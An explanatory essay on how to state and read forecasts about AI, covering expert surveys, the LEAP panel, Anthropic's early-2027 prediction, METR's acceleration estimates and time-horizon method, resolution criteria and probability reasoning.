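# How to state forecasts about future AI so that they are not reported as present facts

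## What makes a statement about AI a forecast rather than a finding?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about how likely a future event or value is, such as machines writing most software by a certain year or a model reaching a certain test score. A finding is a statement about what somebody has observed or measured, and it is true or false at the time of writing. Researchers, companies and journalists publish both, often on the same page, so readers can easily mistake a forecast for a finding. This mistake is more likely with AI than with most subjects, because the companies that build AI systems also publish measurements of them, plans for them and speculation about their future effects.

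### One subject, five kinds of statement

In 2026, several organisations wrote about how much AI is speeding up AI research, but they made different kinds of claims.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a measurement of how much the company's research staff use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). By mid-August, the staff were running 3.1 workdays of agents for every workday of human labour. A recount of the logs could show that this figure is wrong, but evidence that the agents' work was useless could not, because the figure measures only how long the agents ran.

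METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates something about the present. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR inferred this rate from test scores, interviews and internal data rather than measuring it directly, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Better evidence about the same months could overturn the estimate today. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation from test scores, the estimated speed-up fell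 from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI well beyond the best human experts) within a year. Readers can check this forecast in November 2027, but only if the acceleration does compound. If it fades, Cotra's claim will remain untested, but a reader who dropped the "if" will have been wrong.

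OpenAI also has a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI hasn't built one by April 2028, it will have missed the goal, but the statement that it had the goal will still be true. Because OpenAI gave no probability of success, the miss would not be evidence against any stated probability.

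A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, sketches three such futures, and in one of them AI systems design and build their own successors while the supply of computing power sets the pace. Anthropic gives no date for this and says only that it could happen, so a different outcome would not refute it. A critic would have to show that the scenario is incoherent or impossible. Anthropic also makes some rather loose forecasts when it says that a stall in progress is unlikely and that we are probably heading for a future in which AI does much of the development work and people still set the direction.

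### Where the lines run

An estimate is a judgement, with some error, about a present or past quantity that nobody has measured directly, and it can be hard to distinguish from a finding. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research done by AI as one of three measurements. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.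 A careful writer would call the 26% figure an estimate, because a different grader, or a different definition of "leading", might well have produced another percentage.

The distinction between estimates and forecasts is much clearer. The evidence that would settle an estimate already exists, even if a company keeps it private, while the evidence that would settle a forecast does not exist yet. Statements about past trends therefore belong with the findings. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A statement that the score will grow at the same rate next year is a forecast, even if past growth has been steady.

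A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, as with Cotra's "if acceleration compounds". A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, which its author does not claim is the most likely. Extrapolation is a method of forecasting. A goal is a statement of intent, which may come with a forecast of success.

Forecasters build on estimates of the present, which may themselves be disputed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the number and argues that accepting it would mean expecting powerful AI radically sooner. The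 two also disagree about how much uplift would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had argued that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, while the Redwood piece guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. Staff surveys are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed one in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately.

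An early attempt to sort claims about AI's future came from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*. A prediction, in their sense, is anything that "constrains our expectation of the future", which lets in conditional claims and claims that something will never happen. They distinguished four types:

- Timeline and outcome predictions give a date for a milestone. Their example is Alan Turing's, that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000. (A page earlier they had put it more exactly, as a 30% pass rate, so even here a forecast lost a detail on its way into a list.)
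- Scenarios have an if-then form: if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. In the terms used above, that is a conditional forecast.
- Plans are claims that a particular project would succeed if someone carried it out, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements cover obstacles and general claims about the field, for instance that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works.

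Their database contained 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 counted as timeline predictions. The category of plans may be the most useful for reading company announcements, because stating a goal is different from claiming that it will be met. OpenAI's March 2028 date, for example, becomes a prediction only when someone adds that the plan will work.

Armstrong and Sotala also advise reducing a claim to what an observer could check. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can perform better than average in every circumstance. This is compatible with a program that outperforms people in every situation a person will ever meet, so as a forecast it rules out almost nothing, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

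### Why the verb does not settle it

The choice of "can" or "will" doesn't reliably show whether a statement is a forecast, although readers tend to hear "can" as a report and "will" as a prediction. *When AI builds itself* has exceptions to both. Anthropic writes there that a company with 100 staff "can increasingly do the work" of one ten times its size, and gives as its reason that each employee will have a pyramid of agents underneath. This "can" depends on a projection about how businesses will take up AI. Anthropic also writes that it "will organize conversations" with policymakers and others, which is a plan. Its statement that humans "will stop writing code entirely" once AI's code is as good as theirs is a conditional forecast. It is an odd one, because Anthropic describes the two as roughly equal already in the same document and gives no date for when humans will stop.

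The present tense can also hide a future date. OpenAI writes that it is "making strong progress toward" an automated researcher by March 2028. When the company first announced that target in 2025, The Decoder reported it as a goal that OpenAI "aims" to complete, while The Information reported it as a forecast, calling it a "very specific prediction".

A statement about AI is a forecast or a plan if its truth depends on something that had not yet happened when it was written. This holds whatever verb the statement uses, because the writer could not have observed the outcome.

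### The five parts of a forecast

To understand a forecast and check it later, a reader needs to know who made it and when, as well as its target, forecast horizon, assumptions, method and uncertainty. The target is the event or quantity being forecast, and the forecast horizon is the date or period by which it is to happen. The assumptions are what the forecaster took for granted about the world until then. The method is how the forecaster reached the answer, and the uncertainty is how sure they are of it.

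Consider an invented sentence that has none of this: "AI will soon do the work of scientists."

Without a clear target, readers can't tell whether "the work" means running experiments that somebody else designed or choosing which questions to ask, or whether one laboratory would be enough. "Soon" sets no deadline, so no date can show the sentence to be wrong. The sentence also leaves out its assumptions. If a government restricts the training of large models next year, readers won't know whether the forecast still stands or depended on there being no such restriction. Nor does the sentence give its method, which could be a trend line, a survey of two thousand researchers or a casual conversation, and these deserve very different weight. Because it gives no probability, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 55% could write the same words as one who thinks it is 99%.

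If a forecast doesn't name the forecaster, readers can't tell whether that person sells the product. A forecast also needs the date it was written, even if it includes a deadline, because repeating "within five years" three years later gives the forecaster three extra years.

### Probability in plain words

Forecasters state uncertainty as probabilities. The year 2030 will happen only once, so a probability about it is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance would be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize by drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Two honest people with different information can give different probabilities. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, because even events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

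A forecast of a date needs more than one number. The forecaster can divide 100% among the possible years and "never", which gives a probability distribution. Its median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Its mode is the single most likely year, which can fall years before the median if much of the probability lies on late dates. An interval is a range with a probability attached, so an 80% interval from 2029 to 2045 means that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of the event happening between those years.

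Published estimates also have intervals, but these can mean something different. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's growth figure of 1.9 times has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Strictly, this means that if METR could repeat the exercise many times on fresh data, about 95% of the intervals it computed would contain the true value, provided its statistical model was right. The interval doesn't account for doubt about the model. Across alternative analyses, METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR expressed a degree of belief informally when it wrote that its overall judgement was "about twice" but that it would not be surprised by something nearer 1.3 or 3.

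A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Testing calibration requires many forecasts whose dates have passed. Weather forecasters collect one every day, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have hardly any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

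### Deciding before anyone knows

An official who mistakes OpenAI's March 2028 goal for a settled fact may build a whole policy around that month. It is also a mistake, and can do as much harm, to drop the matter until something happens because the date is only a goal.

Suppose that preparing for an event costs *C*, being caught unprepared costs *L*, and preparation prevents the whole loss. Preparing then saves money, on average, whenever the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. If preparation costs 2 million and the loss would be 100 million, the threshold is 2%, so a forecaster who says 5% and one who says 50% should both advise preparing.

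In practice, preparation rarely prevents the whole loss, and the size of the loss, *L*, is itself a forecast. Almost any precaution will pass the rule if someone makes *L* large enough, so the comparison also has to include other uses of the money.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the policy research organisation RAND, make the same case from military practice, where defence planners argue about how likely a contingency is but do not wait for agreement before working out a response. They add that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may reasonably make different choices because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They also point out that a 20% chance of some event gives an official little idea whether a particular measure would raise or lower that chance. They therefore want forecasters to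 answer conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would move under a different level of investment or diplomatic strategy.

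## What exactly is predicted, and by when?

Officials can prepare for an event only if they know which event the forecaster meant, and small changes in the description of an AI milestone can move its forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

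### Every task and every occupation

The survey team defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined full automation of labour as the point when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that machines can do each one without help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. For both definitions, the team told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

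Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. A forecaster who accepts this must give full automation at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year, and so a median date no later than HLMI's. As a group, the respondents gave full automation a lower probability and a later median date, as they had in both earlier rounds of the survey.

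| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents gave a date for full automation only after giving dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thinking of a job likely to be among the last automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody who has only read the words "every task". Some respondents may also believe that a job involves more than its tasks.

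Whatever the cause of the gap, a writer can make powerful AI look close by citing 2047 or remote by citing 2116, and truthfully credit the same survey either way. The gap also limits what we can learn from either date about when powerful AI will arrive. Most respondents probably didn't have a settled view for the survey to record, since two descriptions of nearly the same event produced answers 69 years apart.

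### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey team also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to be that likely to have arrived. The other half were given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. Someone with a firm view could use the same probability distribution to answer either version.

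Counting from 2023, respondents who supplied the years reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 17 years, or 2040, while those who supplied the probabilities reached it in 34 years, or 2057. The team assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the difference comes from the wording and not from who answered each version. The same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

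This effect is larger than the survey's best-known result, the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But it doesn't explain that fall, because both rounds mixed the two versions. Even the slower half in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years all respondents together gave in 2022.

The 2047 date combines both versions. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. So it is wrong to say that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047, because the team didn't count how many do.

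The team also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years to human level, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far below the 93 years for full automation.

No later round had replaced these figures by early 2026. Sarma and colleagues, writing at that time, called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, listed no results from a newer round. The 2047 figure therefore reflects what researchers thought in 2023.

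### Three things called AGI

Forecasters often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for whatever milestone they have in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages it can cover: somebody has built a system with the capability, organisations have deployed it, and society has changed as a result. Years can pass between these stages. A model might be able to do a bookkeeper's job long before most firms let it, and firms might use it widely before wages or growth change noticeably.

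Questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) show what a forecast about each stage looks like. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests) also take part. Panellists give reasons for their answers, and on many questions they give a low, a middle and a high value instead of a single number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first results, from a panel of 339 experts.

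For capability, experts predicted what score AI would reach on FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. For deployment, they predicted what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, and their median forecast was 18% in 2030. For social change, they predicted where AI would stand in 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

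The baseline for a numerical forecast can change after people have answered. When panellists forecast the share of work hours, the survey showed them a current level of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues adopted its midpoint of 4.1%. They therefore describe the forecast of 18% as roughly four times the current level, but it was nine times the level the panellists had been shown.

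A label can also be broader than what forecasters considered. LEAP's question about white-collar employment covered six occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. An article that reported the answer as a forecast for "office jobs" would extend it to millions of clerks and accountants the question did not cover.

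Careful writers also confuse capability with deployment. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's definition excluded deployment. A reader relying on their summary would take 2116 as the date by which machines will actually have taken over all jobs, and might well attribute the gap between 2047 and 2116 to slow adoption, which respondents were told to ignore.

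The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent LEAP forecast of AGI under a heading that gives a median of "by 2050". The heading leaves out the definition of AGI and the condition on the date. In spring 2026, panellists forecast AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

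Multiplying the two steps gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). A straight line between those points reaches 50% at about 2057. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to the two steps may come from different people, but "by 2050" is several years too early as an unconditional median.

A footnote in the same post defines AGI as a system better than the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That bar is higher than the 90th percentile, and the footnote mentions no cost limit, so readers can't be sure which definition the panellists had in mind. Both definitions differ from HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it would be a mistake to compare 2050 with 2047 and conclude that expert opinion had hardly moved since 2023.

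### Writing the test in advance

Resolution criteria are the test, written in advance, for whether the target was reached. Good criteria name the quantity, the data source, the date, and what happens if the source disappears. For a LEAP question about the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, the criteria specify the level of automation and rely on credible reports, such as the financial reports of major ride-hailing companies. The cutoff for the later date is 1 January 2031. If no credible reports exist, the institute decides with the help of at least three experts from outside the panel. Panellists also saw a starting figure of about 0.27%, which the institute calculated by dividing roughly 36,000 self-driving rides a day by 13.6 million total rides a day.

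*Best practices for question writing*, an online guide, lists the ways such tests fail. They can use ambiguous terms, such as "AGI", or underspecified criteria, which don't cover every outcome. The guide's example of underspecified criteria is a question that resolves "yes" if a journal article finds machines better than people at transcribing speech. The answer is unclear if an article finds machines better at transcribing business meetings but worse at most other speech.

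Other questions come out "yes" for reasons their writers never intended. Forecasters once had to say whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone by a certain year. The question's writers had a military clash in mind, but deaths from a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would also have counted.

An outcome can also depend on something dull. The date of the first superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds may depend mainly on whether any well-funded team bothers to build one. If so, a forecast of that date is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

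These faults are easier to see in a question under repair. Suppose that someone begins with this:

> Will AI soon replace call-centre workers?

"Replace" could refer to any of the three stages: a system can handle the calls, companies use it for most calls, or the jobs disappear. A forecast about the jobs can use the count that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes.

> Will the number of customer service representatives in the United States fall by 2030?

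This version is clearer, but a forecaster could answer "yes" without thinking about AI, because the count was already falling. According to the LEAP survey, it fell 4.6%, from 2,858,710 in May 2023 to 2,725,930 in May 2024. If the decline continued at that rate, the count in May 2030 would be about 25% lower than in May 2024, so the threshold should be a drop well over 25%.

> Will the number of customer service representatives in the United States be at least 45% lower in May 2030 than in May 2024?

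The number could still drop because companies moved their call centres abroad or because of a deep recession. To keep the question about AI, somebody has to judge the cause, and the author should decide in advance who. The Bureau might also merge the occupation with another one. LEAP's employment question deals with this by using the percentage change in the closest parent category, which works here because the threshold is a percentage, not a number of jobs.

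> Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report at least 45% fewer customer service representatives for May 2030 than for May 2024, and will at least two of three labour economists, chosen before forecasting begins, attribute most of the fall to AI? If the Bureau no longer counts this occupation separately, the percentage change in the closest parent category is used instead. If it publishes no figure for May 2030 by the end of 2031, the question is cancelled.

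Two people who disagree about AI could now bet on the answer and agree afterwards on who won. But the question covers only one occupation in one country, and it depends on the opinion of three economists. It would also resolve "no" if AI answered nearly every call while companies moved the staff to other duties under the same job title. An author interested in the wider effect of AI on work needs several such questions and shouldn't present the answer to one of them as if it settled the rest.

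### The 23% that was not a probability

Even when a question has clear criteria, people can misreport the answers. This happened with the first LEAP report, which the Forecasting Research Institute released on 10 November 2025.

The panellists had read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI would be a capable assistant that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it would be able to do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and self-driving taxis could go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, no freelance software engineer could outperform AI, and AI systems doing research on their own would compress years of work into months or less.

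The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute will survey the panel in December 2030 to resolve it. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In the report's summary, Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as a probability rather than a share of panelists, writing that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world that most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

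A forecast of a candidate's vote share is different from a forecast of the candidate's chance of winning. Someone who expects a candidate to receive 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The size of the error depends on what a panellist believes about the other panellists. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is then

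*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

This equals *p* if the whole panel would recognise the right scenario, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Otherwise it equals *p* only by coincidence. For example, one panellist might think rapid progress is 10% likely and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.08 + 0.153, or about 23%. A second panellist might think rapid progress is 35% likely and expect shares of 60% and 3%, which also gives about 23%. Their answers look identical, although the second panellist considers rapid progress more than three times as likely as the first does.

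Two readers raised the problem in November 2025 after comparing the summary with the question in the appendix. They also pointed out that some of the institute's descriptions omitted the words "best matching". A panellist had to choose the closest of three scenarios, with no option for "none of these", so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in the rapid scenario had come true. One reader thought that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, since it has robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes. A co-author of the report replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that the panellists disagreed about the present as well as the future.

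The institute asked indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas a vote of the panel produces a definite number. One of its researchers also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism had no large effect on the results. That is partly fair, and the critics themselves noted that the mistake concerned one question among 18. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, and the institute had used it, along with forecasts about white-collar jobs and famous unsolved mathematics problems, to contrast its experts with the leaders of AI companies.

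By early December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. A copy of the first version, with the "23% chance" in its summary, stayed on another website.

The corrected sentence still relies on the original answers. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question as a request for a personal probability, and others probably did the same, since the scenario descriptions run to several pages. The 23% therefore likely mixes forecast vote shares with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

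One of the critics suggested splitting the question. Panellists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the probability that it would be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of the panel they expected to agree with them. The institute's AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the problem more simply by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a real probability of a definite event.

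### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Companies rarely give resolution criteria for their forecasts, so somebody else has to supply them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and referred to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei sums up powerful AI there as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes a system that could use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

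Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 is more specific than most such statements, but it leaves a lot open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, tries to restate it so that an observer could check it. Redwood, a safety research group that doubted the forecast, thus had to write the test for it, and the piece invites corrections in case it misread what Anthropic meant.

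It first replaces "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" with work that such a system should be able to do. Powerful AI should be able to do all or virtually all of AI research and development without human help. The same should hold for the scientific research that people could do remotely at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields, though not at all of them at once. Powerful AI should also be able to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer.

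Redwood Research would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI systems obviously could do none of what it predicts by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". This test works better for recognizing a clear failure than a clear success. If AI could run AI research by then but still failed at most office work, the two sides might still disagree about whether the forecast was right. Redwood treats automated AI research as the minimum that the forecast implies and the easiest part to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. The public might have to wait, because a company can delay releasing its strongest model.

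Anthropic also gave no probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but other statements from the company used "could" or "pretty well on track", which suggest less. Redwood used about 50% as a working assumption for Anthropic's probability and put its own estimate at around 6%, mainly because such an early date would need progress far faster than the trends it had looked at. The same piece still calls transformative AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

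When both sides give probabilities, a reader can work out how much the outcome should count. If powerful AI does not appear by the deadline, that result would favour a forecaster who gave it a 6% chance over one who gave it 50%, but only by a factor of 0.94/0.5, or a little under two. If it does appear, the result would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 0.5/0.06, or about eight. One failed forecast would therefore be fairly weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement, as Redwood also notes, although it adds that supporters of the forecast should still admit that it was wrong.

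Redwood Research wanted forecasts for the months before the deadline, because people can learn little from a single deadline. Anthropic had published hardly any such forecasts, so Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and sketched what should happen before then. In that scenario, research engineers at AI companies would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. AI would fully or almost fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and the rest of AI research by February 2027.

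These intermediate steps need definitions as well. The 1.8 figure measures speed, so the fourfold output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 does not show that it has been exceeded. Anthropic's later estimate that Claude led 26% of its research uses a third scale.

In December 2026 the forecast is still open, with about seven months left before Redwood's deadline. The 6% estimate dates from autumn 2025. A writer who quotes it as the current chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would be ignoring a year of new evidence.

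### When the clock starts

"Within five years" sets a deadline, unlike "soon", but the deadline moves if the date of the statement gets lost. When Redwood wrote in autumn 2025 that transformative AI was plausible in five years and likely within ten, it meant late 2030 and late 2035. Copying that sentence into a 2028 report without its date moves the forecast to 2033 and 2038.

Publication delays can also lead readers to misdate a forecast. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023, but the journal version came out in October 2025. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 narrower tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible "within the next ten years". A reader who counts from the journal's date gets 2035, but the respondents meant 2033.

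A calendar year removes this problem but creates a smaller one, because "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. In the LEAP report it means the end of the year. Murphy and colleagues used 31 December 2030 or 1 January 2031 in several questions and shortened both to "by 2030" in the summary. A reader who takes the phrase to mean the start of 2030 shortens a five-year forecast by a fifth.

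A forecast that names a year also needs the date it was made. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for HLMI, and the 2023 survey, which polled a similar group of researchers a little over a year later, gave 2047. Without the survey dates, readers could mistake these for the views of two opposing camps. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That year was more than three years away when they answered, and it now begins in less than a month. A writer who says AI researchers "believe" this figure attributes to them a view about the coming year that nobody has asked them for.

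## How was the forecast made, and what can that method show?

The method behind a forecast determines which evidence could change it. The 2047 date for HLMI comes from an October 2023 survey of researchers' opinions. In January 2026, Cotra extended a measured trend to forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. Disappointing test results would have weakened Cotra's forecast immediately, but the 2047 figure would have stayed the same until somebody repeated the survey.

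Most published dates for advanced AI come from one of five methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can support | What a report of it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Opinions of many specialists at one time | Median dates or probabilities | Claims about what a field believed | Who answered, when, the exact question, how the team combined the answers |
| Panel or market | Repeated forecasts or bets on questions with a fixed test | A probability that moves with the news | Forecasts of near-term events | The date, the resolution criteria, the number of forecasters or the money at stake |
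| Trend extrapolation | Past measurements and a choice of curve | The date when the curve reaches a threshold | Claims about what follows if the trend continues | The starting value and its error, the period fitted, the curve, the threshold |
| Simulation model | Data, plus guesses at quantities nobody has measured | A spread of dates | Claims about how assumptions lead to dates | Which inputs are guesses, who made them, what other values would give |
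| Scenario | An author's view of how one event leads to another | A story | Planning | That it is one path of many, and how likely the author thinks it is |

Sarma and colleagues discuss all of these in their review for RAND. They also treat corporate spending as an implicit forecast, since a few technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. They warn that this signal is partly circular, because the companies that spend the most often also make the boldest claims.

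The review needs checking before anyone quotes it. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The medians it reports match those in the survey paper, but its methods chapter defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The 2023 survey asked about machines that can do every task, which is much harder to achieve, so anyone who copies the chapter's definition will attach the 2047 median to the wrong event.

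### Surveys, panels and markets

A survey is good evidence of what researchers in a field believed at the time, but weaker evidence about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of old predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. The 2023 median forecast for HLMI, 24 years away, fits that pattern, but the 2022 median of 37 years does not. People who choose a career in AI may also expect more from it than equally well-informed outsiders do.

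Panels such as LEAP survey the same people repeatedly, so a change in the median is less likely to come from a change in who answered. Forecasting sites update continuously. On Metaculus, users post probabilities and the site scores them, while on prediction markets they bet. Both methods have good records on well-specified questions that resolve soon. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. According to a footnote in the same review, such estimates fell to "five years from 2025", or 2030, but it is unclear whether this refers to the same question. A quoted Metaculus date should therefore come from the question page, along with the criteria and the day of the estimate.

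A forecasting site has to define an AI milestone by criteria that somebody can check, and a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to reach than the broad idea behind it. This is probably why these sites give earlier dates than surveys do, even when the two groups of forecasters agree about AI.

Market prices can also misstate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI exists by then, and pays no interest in the meantime. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 50 cents for it in 2026, even if certain of winning. A newspaper that reported this price as a 50% chance would greatly understate the trader's confidence. Few people trade on such questions, so a rich trader with a stake in AI companies could also move the price.

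Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued for months about the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements instead of opinions. Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's task time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

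METR first needs tasks that take people a known amount of time. The suite it has used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For some tasks, mainly long ones, it has no reliable times and mostly relies on expert estimates. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had times from people.

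Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The task time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 1/2, and the slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what its results imply, the formula gives an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. A report therefore has to give the success rate along with the horizon, because the same model has a "12-hour" or a "one-hour" horizon depending on the rate.

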